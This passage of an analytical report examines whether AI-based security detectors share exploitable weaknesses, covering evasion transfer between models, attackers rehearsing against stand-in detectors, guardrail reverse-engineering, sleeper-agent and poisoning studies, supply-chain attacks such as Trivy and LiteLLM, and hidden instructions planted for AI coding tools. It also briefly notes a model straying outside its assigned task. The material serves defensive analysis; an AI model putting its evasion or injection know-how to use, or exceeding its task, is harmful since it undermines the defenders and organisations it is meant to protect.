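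The detectors were also language models used on their own with fixed instructions. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 54% of harmless code, so few companies would use it in that form to decide which code to accept. Sun and colleagues did not test human reviewers or products that combine a language model with conventional analysis.

*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) describes an earlier attack on code analysis that worked against models from three companies. Evasions made with GPT-4o also consistently fooled Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models are all old now, and the newer evidence comes from attacks on AI systems that write code.

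*NameTrap* (2026) tested inputs that lead coding agents to introduce a flaw. Inputs made with one model worked at least once on a different model in 52% of the pairs tested in the OpenCode product, 73% in Claude Code and 70% in Codex. Counting a single success is a lenient measure, and success rates within a pair varied widely. In about a quarter of the 261 pairs, the inputs worked better on the other model than on the one used to make them. The inputs were made separately for each product, so the results don't show whether an attack carries over between products.

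*Usability as a Weapon* (2026), which also concerns code-writing models, suggests why the results differ so much. Tasks that pressured a model to deliver more functions at the expense of security transferred from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.2 61% of the time, and between most other pairs 25% to 45% of the time. Tasks that dictated how the model should write the code transferred from DeepSeek-V3.2 to other models only 5% to 16% of the time. Many models seem to put usefulness before security, but they vary more in how they respond to instructions about coding style.

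### How many evasions defeat a whole market

Transfer between two models doesn't show how many evasions an attacker would need to defeat most of a market. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues designed their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, to answer this. For a pool of *M* models, it is

*k* ÷ *M*,

where *k* is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the pool. A model counts as defeated if any one of the inputs works on it.

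In a pool of five models, for example, input A might defeat three, input B one more, and input C the last. If no better inputs exist, the score is 1/5, or 0.2, for defeating 60% of the pool, 0.4 for 80%, and 0.6 for the whole pool. A lower score means the pool is closer to a monoculture.

At the earlier prices, with 200 organisations behind each model, A earns $300,000 and costs $100,000 to develop. B and C each earn only the $100,000 they cost, so a criminal has no reason to develop them. The score for 60% of this pool therefore matters more to defenders than the score for all of it.

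Average transfer can miss differences that this measure detects. Suppose an attacker has three inputs for a pool of four models, and each input defeats two of the models. If the inputs defeat models 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 1 and 3, two inputs are enough to defeat the whole pool. If they defeat models 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, the attacker needs all three. Average transfer is the same in both cases because each input defeats half the pool, but the score on this measure is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

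Finding the fewest inputs that together defeat the required share of the pool is a version of the set-cover problem, in which each input corresponds to the set of models it defeats. No known method can always solve this problem quickly when there are many sets. The paper therefore uses a greedy search, which looks for an input that defeats as many models as possible, removes those models and repeats the search on the rest.

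The greedy search gives an upper bound on the minimum number of inputs, because it finds a set that works but a smaller set may also work. Suppose one input defeats models 1, 2 and 3, another defeats 4, 5 and 6, and a third defeats 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy search takes the third input first because it defeats the most models, and then needs both of the others to defeat models 1 and 6. The score is then 3/6, although the first two inputs would have been enough.

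The search may also miss an input that exists. If it always found the input that defeats the most remaining models, the greedy estimate for a pool of eight would be at most about three times the true minimum. Nobody can check how close a real search comes to that ideal, so a high score may mean either that the models are diverse or that the testers didn't search well enough.

The measure is also limited as evidence in the monoculture debate because it counts every model equally, even though most business customers use models from two companies. An input that defeats only those companies' models could matter more than one that defeats five rarely used ones. The measure also assumes that each model always gives the same answer to the same input, which real products may not do.

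### After learning from the same teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the measure to test whether distillation, in which models learn from another model's outputs, creates shared weaknesses. They started with 20 small models that recognise handwritten digits and trained them all on labels from one teacher model. The individual models were about as hard to fool as before, but an attacker needed fewer distinct inputs to defeat 85% of the pool. In this simple setting, sharing a teacher made the models' weaknesses more alike.

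They then tested two pools of language models, one of eight and one of six. They trained both pools on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the number of inputs their search needed, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

| Pool and share to defeat | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
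| Eight models, half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

These tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests. They did not involve security products or attack detection, and models that share weaknesses in refusing requests could have quite different weaknesses in recognising malware.

Even before the extra training, one or two inputs were usually enough to defeat half the models in either pool. Geer and colleagues proposed limiting each operating system to half the market. If defensive models behaved like the models in these pools, a similar limit on each one would do little to stop an attacker from reaching half of all organisations.

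It is uncertain how much the shared teachers contributed to the fall in scores. A pool gets the maximum score of 1 if the search never defeats the required share of its models, and a model that answers the unmodified harmful request counts as already defeated. The average scores would therefore fall if the extra training simply made each model worse at refusing, even if the remaining weaknesses were no more alike. In a third pool, of ten small language models, the score for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. That is consistent with shared weaknesses, but the two percentages measure different things and can't simply be subtracted. Giving each model a different teacher and the same amount of training would separate the two explanations.

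The six-model pool is also an odd choice for studying lost resistance, because its original models had no safety training. The digit experiment is clearer evidence that a shared teacher can give models shared weaknesses. The language-model results suggest that the same thing happens at a larger scale.

### From a fooled model to a breach

An evasion that works against every organisation's model still has to get past their other defences. If it fools the model at a thousand organisations, and each has its own second control that stops 90% of such attacks, about 100 suffer a breach. If they all share the second control too, the attack may breach all of them.

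An intruder who gets past the first check must still take further steps, such as searching for passwords or copying files, and each step could raise an alarm. In the investigation test by Anand and colleagues, the five models found between 1 and 7 of an intruder's 19 moves between machines. If those rates applied independently to every move, the weakest model would notice at least one of five moves about 24% of the time, and the best about 90%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model that misses one quiet move may miss the next for the same reason.

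Code review leaves fewer later chances to catch an evasion, although the edits that fool a reviewer may look strange. Sun and colleagues note that simple checks on coding style might flag some of their edits, and their success rates assume that nobody runs such checks.

Uncertainty about the target also holds attackers back. An evasion with a 28% chance of working will usually fail, and a failed attempt may give the defenders a sample to study and share.

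If defenders don't share what they learn, high transfer can make variety between vendors worse than a monoculture, because all the vendors have the same weakness but each must find and fix it separately. In the earlier example with five providers, this raised the number of breaches from about 100 to about 430. The case for splitting customers among vendors therefore depends on low transfer, and the higher the transfer, the stronger the case for a common service with fast repairs.

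### A test on real products

Settling how far evasions carry over between defenders would require testing current security products with their normal instructions, data and other layers. With the vendors' permission, testers would develop evasions against one product at a time, then try each evasion unchanged against all the others. The test could include the same mix of products as the earlier test of shared misses, plus a second installation of one of them, all set to similar false-alarm rates.

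Each evasion should start from an attack that all the products caught in its original form. The testers would also need to try random alterations of the same size, to separate evasions that transfer between products from attacks that the products would miss after random changes anyway. With 100 evasions for each pair of products, a transfer rate near 28% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 10% or 50%.

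Researchers testing this would record whether the model noticed the attack, whether the whole defence stopped it, and how long that took. They could then calculate how many evasions an attacker needs to defeat the defences of half or nine-tenths of customers, weighting each product by the number of organisations that use it.

As with shared misses, the choice of model would matter to customers only if evasions carried over much more often between products with the same model than between products with different models. If evasions often failed to carry over even between products with the same model, the software around the model would already be providing some of the variety that critics of monoculture want.

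## Whether attackers can rehearse against the defending model

Rehearsal means testing an attack privately, against the defending model or a stand-in for it, before using it on a real target. Without rehearsal, an attacker has to test on live targets, where a failure may alert the defenders. Suppose that one in every hundred variants of an attack gets past a detector. An attacker trying variants on live targets will set off 99 alarms, on average, before the first success. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can find a variant that works without alerting the defenders, then use only that one.

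### Five levels of access

How freely an attacker can rehearse depends on how the defending model is distributed. A security product can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or one available only through an API.

| Access | What the attacker gains | What it costs | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection of an open-weight model | Unlimited trials, and a view of how each change to an attack moves the verdict | Computing time | A download at most |
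| Unlimited private trials on a sealed copy | Unlimited verdicts, but no view inside | Obtaining the copy, and computing time | Nothing, if the copy works offline |
| Logged queries to an API-only model | A limited number of verdicts | A fee for each query, and the risk of losing the account | Every query, and the account that sent it |
| A bought copy of the product | Verdicts from the whole product, including its rules and other checks | A licence | The sale, and whatever the product reports back |
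| A stand-in model | Unlimited trials on a model that may share the target's weaknesses | Computing time, and evasions that fail on the real target | Nothing until the attacker tries the evasion |

Attackers can sometimes get more access than the provider intended. Someone who steals the parameters of an API-only model can inspect it as fully as an open one. A vendor that builds a detector by further training an open model, as CrowdStrike is doing, can keep its own version private, but attackers can download the original and use it as an unusually close stand-in for the detector.

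A bought copy may be the most useful of the five for attacking ordinary customers, because it includes the instructions, rules and other checks that surround the model. A vendor that wants to protect thousands of small companies can't investigate each one closely, so an attacker may be able to pose as one of them. Keeping the underlying model API-only doesn't prevent this. However, the copy lacks information about the intended victim's normal activity.

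A provider that logs queries might notice an attacker rehearsing. But security products receive malicious files all day, so a customer who submits one doesn't stand out. A long series of slightly different versions of the same file is more suspicious, though a customer legitimately testing the product might send the same thing.

Let *s* be the chance that a trial finds a working evasion, and *d* the chance that a failed trial leads the provider to close the account. The attacker finds an evasion before losing the account with probability

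*s* ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*].

| Chance that a failed trial closes the account | Attacker succeeds if 1% of trials work | Attacker succeeds if 28% of trials work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 9% | 80% |

The middle column describes an attacker who starts from nothing, and the right-hand column describes one who has already prepared on a stand-in. The 28% was the best rate for a single kind of edit against GPT-5-mini in the code-review experiment by Sun and colleagues. Monitoring that stops nine in ten unprepared attackers stops only one in five prepared ones. The formula assumes that trials are independent and that losing an account ends the attempt. If the attacker can open new accounts, a 9% chance of success per account leads to success after about 11 accounts on average, so the provider also has to recognise when the same person returns.

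### What full inspection adds

Sun and colleagues measured how much full inspection of a detector helps an attacker. They designed some edits on a stand-in and others directly on the target detector, using its parameters as a guide. The table gives the share of previously caught flaws that each detector missed after the edits, with letters marking the kinds of edit.

| Detector | Kind of edit | Designed on a stand-in | Designed on the detector itself |
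|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | A | 27% | 93% |
| CodeAstra | A | 5% | 85% |
| StarCoder2-15B | B | 4% | 70% |
| CodeAstra | C | 43% | 17% |
| Llama3.1-8B | D | 96% | 65% |

Full inspection made a large difference in the first three rows but did worse than the stand-in in the last two. For CodeAstra, the researchers suspect their search got stuck, so a better search might have done at least as well as the stand-in. For Llama, they think edits designed on a stand-in probably exploit weaknesses that more models share. Most of the figures come from a single run.

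The advantage of designing edits on the defending model itself nearly disappears for an attacker who can try all five kinds. Against CodeAstra, at least one kind worked on 95% of the flaws when the edits were designed on the stand-in, and on 99.9% when they were designed on CodeAstra. For StarCoder2 the figures were 88% and 90%, so hiding the parameters of either model would have protected very little.

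A better stand-in helped attackers considerably against the larger Qwen model but hardly at all against GPT-5-mini. Against the Qwen model, edits of kind A worked 6% to 7% of the time when designed on very small models of the same family, and 27% of the time when designed on a medium-sized one. Against GPT-5-mini, a stronger stand-in raised the success rate only from 11% to 13%. GPT-5-mini itself therefore seems to have been harder to fool, at least with that kind of edit.

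Full inspection takes more computing time. Designing one kind of edit on the larger Qwen model takes about 20 hours on a high-end AI chip, which Sun and colleagues consider too expensive for most attackers. That seems doubtful, because renting the chip at $3 an hour would cost $60, while an evasion that works on a thousand organisations was worth $500,000 in the earlier example. The cost would be higher for today's leading open models, which are far larger, but probably not high enough to deter anyone expecting that much income.

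### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now state this more generally as Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a defence should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except its key.

Modern ciphers meet this standard. Their designs are public, and a common key length of 128 bits allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. An attacker who tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, and would learn nothing from a wrong guess about how close it was. Each user has a different key, and anyone who suspects their key was stolen can replace it in moments.

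A learned detector has no secret that is easy to both protect and replace. Its parameters are the obvious candidate, but every customer of the same model depends on the same parameters, and replacing them completely means training a new model. Each verdict also leaks some information about where the boundary between "harmless" and "malicious" lies. If the detector reports a score, an attacker can see whether a change to the attack has helped.

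The threshold for raising an alarm is easier to change, but it has too few useful values. If customers set it anywhere between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, an attack that scores 39 gets past all of them. An organisation's own records of normal activity are closer to a secret key because outsiders can't easily copy them, though an intruder already inside can study them. Secret settings for each installation could also help, but only if they change which attacks the detector misses.

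Without a key, keeping a model secret mainly delays attackers. Suppose secrecy lengthens the search for an evasion from one week to four months. If the provider changes the model's weaknesses every three months, the evasion will be out of date before the attacker finds it. But if the model stays the same for a year, the attacker still has eight months to use the evasion.

Retraining can replace one weakness with another, so it is a poor substitute for changing a key. Sun and colleagues retrained Llama on examples of all five kinds of edit, then designed new edits against the retrained version. The success rate of one kind fell from 99% to zero, but another's rose from 43% to 90%. The retrained model also caught 25% of the flaws in unedited code, down from 31%.

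Keeping a model's weights private does not by itself prevent attackers from learning what it will block. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), substitute models trained on the answers of three hosted systems learned to predict what those systems' safety filters would block. Given one blocked request and one allowed request, the substitutes rated the blocked one as more likely to be blocked 86% to 96% of the time.

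### Attacks that crossed from open models to closed ones

Sun and colleagues still provide the best evidence from a defensive task. Edits they designed on an open model also fooled two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. Those two date from 2024 and August 2025, and no comparable result covers the models that security vendors were using at the end of 2026.

Research on altered images does cover newer models. These images make a model detect something that isn't in the picture. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares several existing methods, in which attackers build the altered image on open models and then try it on closed ones. The most successful of these methods worked in 39.5% of attempts against GPT-4o but only 5.5% against GPT-5.4. Its success rate fell from 14.7% against Gemini 2.5 to 11.1% against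 Gemini 3.1, but rose from 21.5% against Claude 4.6 to 23.5% against Claude 4.7.

Newer closed models are therefore not always harder to fool in this way. Attack success rates also depend heavily on what counts as success. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested a newer method on leading closed models. Success rates fell as the criterion required a closer match to the attacker's goal, and many approached zero under the strictest standard.

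These researchers had a harder task than evading a detector, because they needed the model to give one particular wrong description. But images are easier to alter than attacks, because a picture can be changed in thousands of barely visible ways, while changes to an attack must not stop it from working. The results show that images developed on stand-in models can still fool some closed models in 2026, but they are a weak guide to how often the same approach would fool a security product.

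### How far open models are behind

If open models were many years behind closed ones, they might make poor stand-ins. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as a given open model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber was six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent figure for general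 ability comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared scores on 3 December.

| Published in 2026 | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Epoch AI | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| July, AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July, AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
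| October, Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December, Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the cyber gap has widened since July. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further than the best Chinese one. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

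The four to seven months by which open models lag closed ones give defenders only limited protection against stand-ins. A vendor that adopts a closed model on the day of its release and keeps it for a year will spend the last five to eight months of that year using a model that open ones have already matched. Customers that upgrade slowly will spend longer.

The lag also doesn't measure how well one model can stand in for another. A good stand-in has to share the target's weaknesses, and two models with the same score can have different ones. A weaker model may even be the better stand-in if its developer trained it on the target's outputs, since imitation training made jailbreaks transfer better in experiments by Angell and colleagues. The image attacks in *One Attack to Fool Them All* used three open models and fooled much larger systems. So a narrowing lag probably improves the supply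 of stand-ins, but nobody knows by how much, and a wide lag wouldn't rule out good ones.

Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, costs $1.19 on the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6. That would cover a thousand trials if each used 100,000 tokens. The DeepSeek price is for the company's own service, which could keep records. An attacker who wanted complete privacy would have to run the model on other machines, at a different cost. Smaller models used as stand-ins need little equipment, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an estimate from August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware match the best closed ones within a year.

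### What defenders gain from open weights

Access to a model's parameters helps attackers rehearse, but it also helps honest testers measure the risk. If outside researchers had been limited to a stand-in for the larger Qwen model, they would have found that edits of kind A fooled it 27% of the time. With access to its parameters, they found a rate of 93%. Customers who can't inspect a model have to trust the provider's own tests, which may understate the risk in the same way.

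Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, argues in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that people can fix the vulnerabilities in an open model because everyone can see them. This is truer of ordinary software than of AI models. A programmer can find a faulty line of code by reading it, but testers have to find a model's blind spots by experiment, and fixing them may take a new round of training. The developer can't install the fix on copies that other people have downloaded, so each owner has to update, as Windows owners did in 2003.

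AISI lists further benefits of open models. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to the provider, which matters for a defence that reads private messages and network records. It can also adapt the model to a particular task and use it offline, for instance in a factory whose control systems are deliberately cut off from the internet. The provider cannot change or withdraw the organisation's copy, whereas users of a hosted model can lose access at short notice.

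In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones.

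Defenders may lose little ability to find flaws by choosing open models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli company A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in each run, and GLM-5.3 found 86%, the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models. DeepSeek's lead was only one flaw in 14. The closed models came from Google, OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, and all the models worked inside A Security's own software. DeepSeek also strayed outside its assigned task more often than the others, which could be a problem on live systems.

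CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

### The argument for letting defenders go first

Supporters of restricted access want to give defenders an advantage by controlling who may use the most capable models, a strategy they call differential access. Under it, developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone and give extra help to important defenders who are slow to adopt them. They offer medium-risk capabilities to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. They deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, except to a few defenders, preferably those whose work protects many others, such as the makers of widely used software.

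Anthropic followed the strictest version with its Mythos model in April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that this gave defenders a head start before an open model with similar abilities appeared about five months later. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic sells the restricted models, so it benefits from this argument.

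Some outside evidence suggests that the head start was useful. Mediafax's Romanian-language article *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a study of 13 large American companies that received Mythos. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than the change at 267 Chinese technology firms would have predicted. The gain was only about 40% when compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, and the study counts disclosures without showing how many attacks they prevented.

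Even supporters of restricting access to AI models recognise that attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open one. If defenders can't get comparable tools, restriction leaves them worse off than the attackers. Checking identities also takes work and favours large organisations over the small ones that need the most help. Infoblox, a network security company, advises businesses to plan as though attackers will eventually have extremely capable AI, whatever policymakers do.

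The advantage may already be small for some tasks. Mediafax also describes a test by the evaluation company Vals in which models attacked simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder of two scenarios, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the danger that restriction is meant to prevent was exaggerated. A few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after October's wave of serious software flaws, he largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

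This debate is mostly about how to stop people from using a capable model to carry out attacks. Stopping attackers from rehearsing against the model is a separate aim, and the two can conflict. A model that only 50 vetted organisations can use is hard to rehearse against, but it protects few people directly. Once a vendor builds it into a product for 50,000 customers, attackers may be able to buy the product and test whether it catches their attacks, even if they can't use the model to write them.

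### Finding out whether API-only defences do better

Comparing existing open and closed detectors can't show whether restricted access reduces evasion. GPT-5-mini resisted Sun and colleagues' edits better than Llama did, but it is also a newer and stronger model. A fair test would keep the defence the same and vary only attackers' access to it.

A provider could give separate groups of testers different levels of access to one product, with equal time and money. Every group should be free to use open models as stand-ins for the product, because real attackers can. The provider would monitor the group limited to logged queries as it monitors ordinary customers, without knowing which accounts belonged to testers. The test would mainly measure how often each group produced an evasion that worked on its first use against a fresh installation. If the true rates were 10% with logged queries and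 20% with full inspection, about 200 independent attempts per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Some developers also create a natural experiment by offering a model before releasing its parameters. In July, for example, AISI was waiting for the parameters of Kimi K3 so it could test the model. If a security product used such a model, researchers could compare how often attacks got past the product before and after the release. Because attackers' methods improve over time, they would also need to track a similar product whose model had no change in access.

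Records of real breaches would be the most persuasive evidence, but counting reported evasions would make products that notice fewer of them look better. Investigators would instead have to check stored files and logs after each breach to establish whether the detector had examined the attack and let it through. They would also have to allow for differences in customers, because a product that guards banks attracts more determined attackers than one that guards small shops.

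## When the security tool itself is compromised

An attacker who controls a security product doesn't need to evade its model or test attacks against it. The product already runs inside the customer's systems, and customers expect it to open files, contact its maker and shut down other programs.

### Why security tools attract attackers

Antivirus software needs permission to read every file on a machine and stop any program. Code scanners often run in a release pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and publishes a company's software. Many companies keep their publishing keys there. The criminal group TeamPCP attacked several such tools in March 2026. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs explains in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that these tools tend to run where valuable passwords and keys are kept.

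Many security tools update themselves, so a new version can reach thousands of customers before any of them has checked it. Other defences also make exceptions for trusted tools. Firewalls let them contact their makers' servers, and administrators often set antivirus programs to ignore the tools' folders.

Some software has similar access without being a security tool. Management tools, such as SolarWinds Orion and Kaseya VSA, let administrators monitor or control many machines from one place. AI gateways, such as LiteLLM, pass requests from a company's programs to different AI models. A defensive product may depend on both. LiteLLM connects to more than 100 model providers and can hold a key for each, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments in its data.

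### How one intrusion reaches many customers

A supply-chain compromise can start with a stolen password or a key that the supplier forgot to revoke. The intruder uses it to reach the system that builds or publishes the product, then adds malicious code to a release. Customers install the release because it comes from the usual source. The code runs with the product's permissions, and the intruder can choose which customers to attack further.

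The number of organisations that suffer a further attack is

*N* × *w* × *e*,

where *N* is the number of customers who get the product through that channel, *w* is the share who install the malicious release before the supplier withdraws it, and *e* is the share of those whom the attacker goes on to exploit. The product's skill at recognising attacks isn't in the formula.

The best-known example is SolarWinds Orion, a tool for monitoring networks. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly distributed updates containing code that Russian intelligence had planted. About 33,000 customers used Orion, and the company estimated that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. In February 2021 the White House said that the intruders had gone further at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. So at most 55% of customers installed an affected version (*w*), and the intruders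 went further at about 0.6% of those (*e*).

Spies have good reason to keep *e* low, because they want particular targets and each extra victim could expose them. A criminal who can automate the theft has less reason to keep it low.

### Attacks on copies already installed

Attackers can also exploit a flaw in the genuine product without breaking into the supplier's systems. In March 2004 the Witty worm spread through firewalls and intrusion detectors made by Internet Security Systems, about a day after a flaw in them became public. These products had to examine incoming traffic, so an attacker could reach the flaw just by sending traffic to them.

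Colleen Shannon and David Moore, who tracked the Witty worm for the research group CAIDA, counted about 12,000 infected computers. The worm reached most of the vulnerable machines within 45 minutes and then gradually destroyed the data on their disks. Computers without ISS products were safe from it.

Kaseya VSA lets IT companies manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in VSA servers that these companies ran themselves and used the servers to install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure had warned Kaseya about flaws in April and had counted over 2,200 VSA servers reachable from the internet. Kaseya said the attack hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers, but up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served.

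### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

The most relevant case for AI defenders began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known software flaws. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a setup mistake in Trivy's release pipeline and stole a powerful key. Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its keys, but some old ones still worked, as the company acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua had not cancelled them all at once, so the attackers may have used a surviving key to steal the new ones, according to the company's statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

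On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also replaced 76 of the 77 published versions of a component that runs Trivy in other companies' pipelines. The malware stole passwords and keys and then let the normal scan run, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua removed the malicious files, but the attackers returned three days later and published more.

On 24 March two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. LiteLLM's pipeline had been automatically running the latest version of Trivy.

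The LiteLLM compromise very likely began with Trivy, which would mean that LiteLLM's developers gave attackers a way in by checking their code for flaws. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states the Trivy origin as fact. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, call it their understanding; outside investigators were still confirming the source when they wrote. In their account, the malicious Trivy ran during a security scan and could read the keys for publishing LiteLLM. This fits Aqua's description of the malware, which searched pipelines for such keys.

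The reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a separate count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

Download counts are a poor measure of victims, because one company's automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times. The security company Hudson Rock gave a better indication in August, when it linked 153 gigabytes of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce among them. The figure measures exposure and doesn't show how many of these companies the attackers then broke into.

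The second attack, on 21 October, had a different cause. In May, LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. They noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and took a second key that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code, according to the company's analysis as reported in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

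The malicious version that followed had about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

| Case | Kind of software | Exposed | Known further harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witty, 2004 | Security | About 12,000 computers | Nearly all infected |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Management | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies |
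| Kaseya VSA, 2021 | Management | Over 2,200 servers | Up to 1,500 businesses, through fewer than 60 direct customers |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Security | Unknown | Very probably LiteLLM |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | AI gateway | 2,488 corporate domains | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | AI gateway | About 49,000 downloads | Stolen credentials tested, number of victims unknown |

Of the six cases, only Witty and Trivy involved security tools in the strict sense, and none involved a defensive AI model giving wrong verdicts. The cases are therefore evidence about privileged software and shared channels, but they provide little evidence about how often attackers will compromise AI defenders in particular.

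### What AI adds

An attacker could choose a blind spot for the model and create it by altering the model's trained parameters or planting examples in its training data. The model might detect attacks as well as ever, except when a file contained a mark that only the attacker knew. A test of the model's accuracy would be unlikely to include that mark.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of such a compromise. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text. The behaviour only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety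 training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

Both teams controlled the training of their own models. An outsider would have to get poisoned text past a developer's filters, and the effect would have to survive all later training. These experiments therefore show that a model can have a hidden fault, but not that a criminal could plant one in Opus or GPT-6 Cyber.

Attacks on the software around a model have already happened. Programmers often build AI agents from shared frameworks, which install other packages automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people could have received the malicious March versions this way without choosing to install LiteLLM. Willison's post lists 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. Two security vendors with different foundation models could therefore expose their customers on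 the same day if both used the same gateway.

Another incident shows that exposure can depend on small design choices. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) says it was unaffected because it calls Mistral's models directly, without using that package.

AI agents add a further risk when they hold passwords or keys and act on text they read. An agent that sorts alerts has to read messages and files written by attackers, much as the ISS products had to examine hostile traffic. If the agent can also reset passwords or change firewall settings, an attacker's text could trick it into doing so, as well as into classifying an attack as harmless. ISS could fix one programming error, but nobody has a complete fix for agents that mistake text for instructions.

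Attackers have tried this on AI coding tools. In February 2026, before the main Trivy attack, someone uploaded two tampered versions of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor. According to Aviatrix (2026), they contained hidden instructions in ordinary language meant to make developers' AI tools collect data. It is unclear how many tools followed the instructions. After the March attack, Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, warned that a compromised agent could impersonate its user across all their accounts, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026).

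The agent platform involved in the October LiteLLM attack only needed to propose code changes, but its developers had given it the organisation owner's key. Anyone who broke into the platform could take that key and use it directly, so the intruder did not have to deceive an agent.

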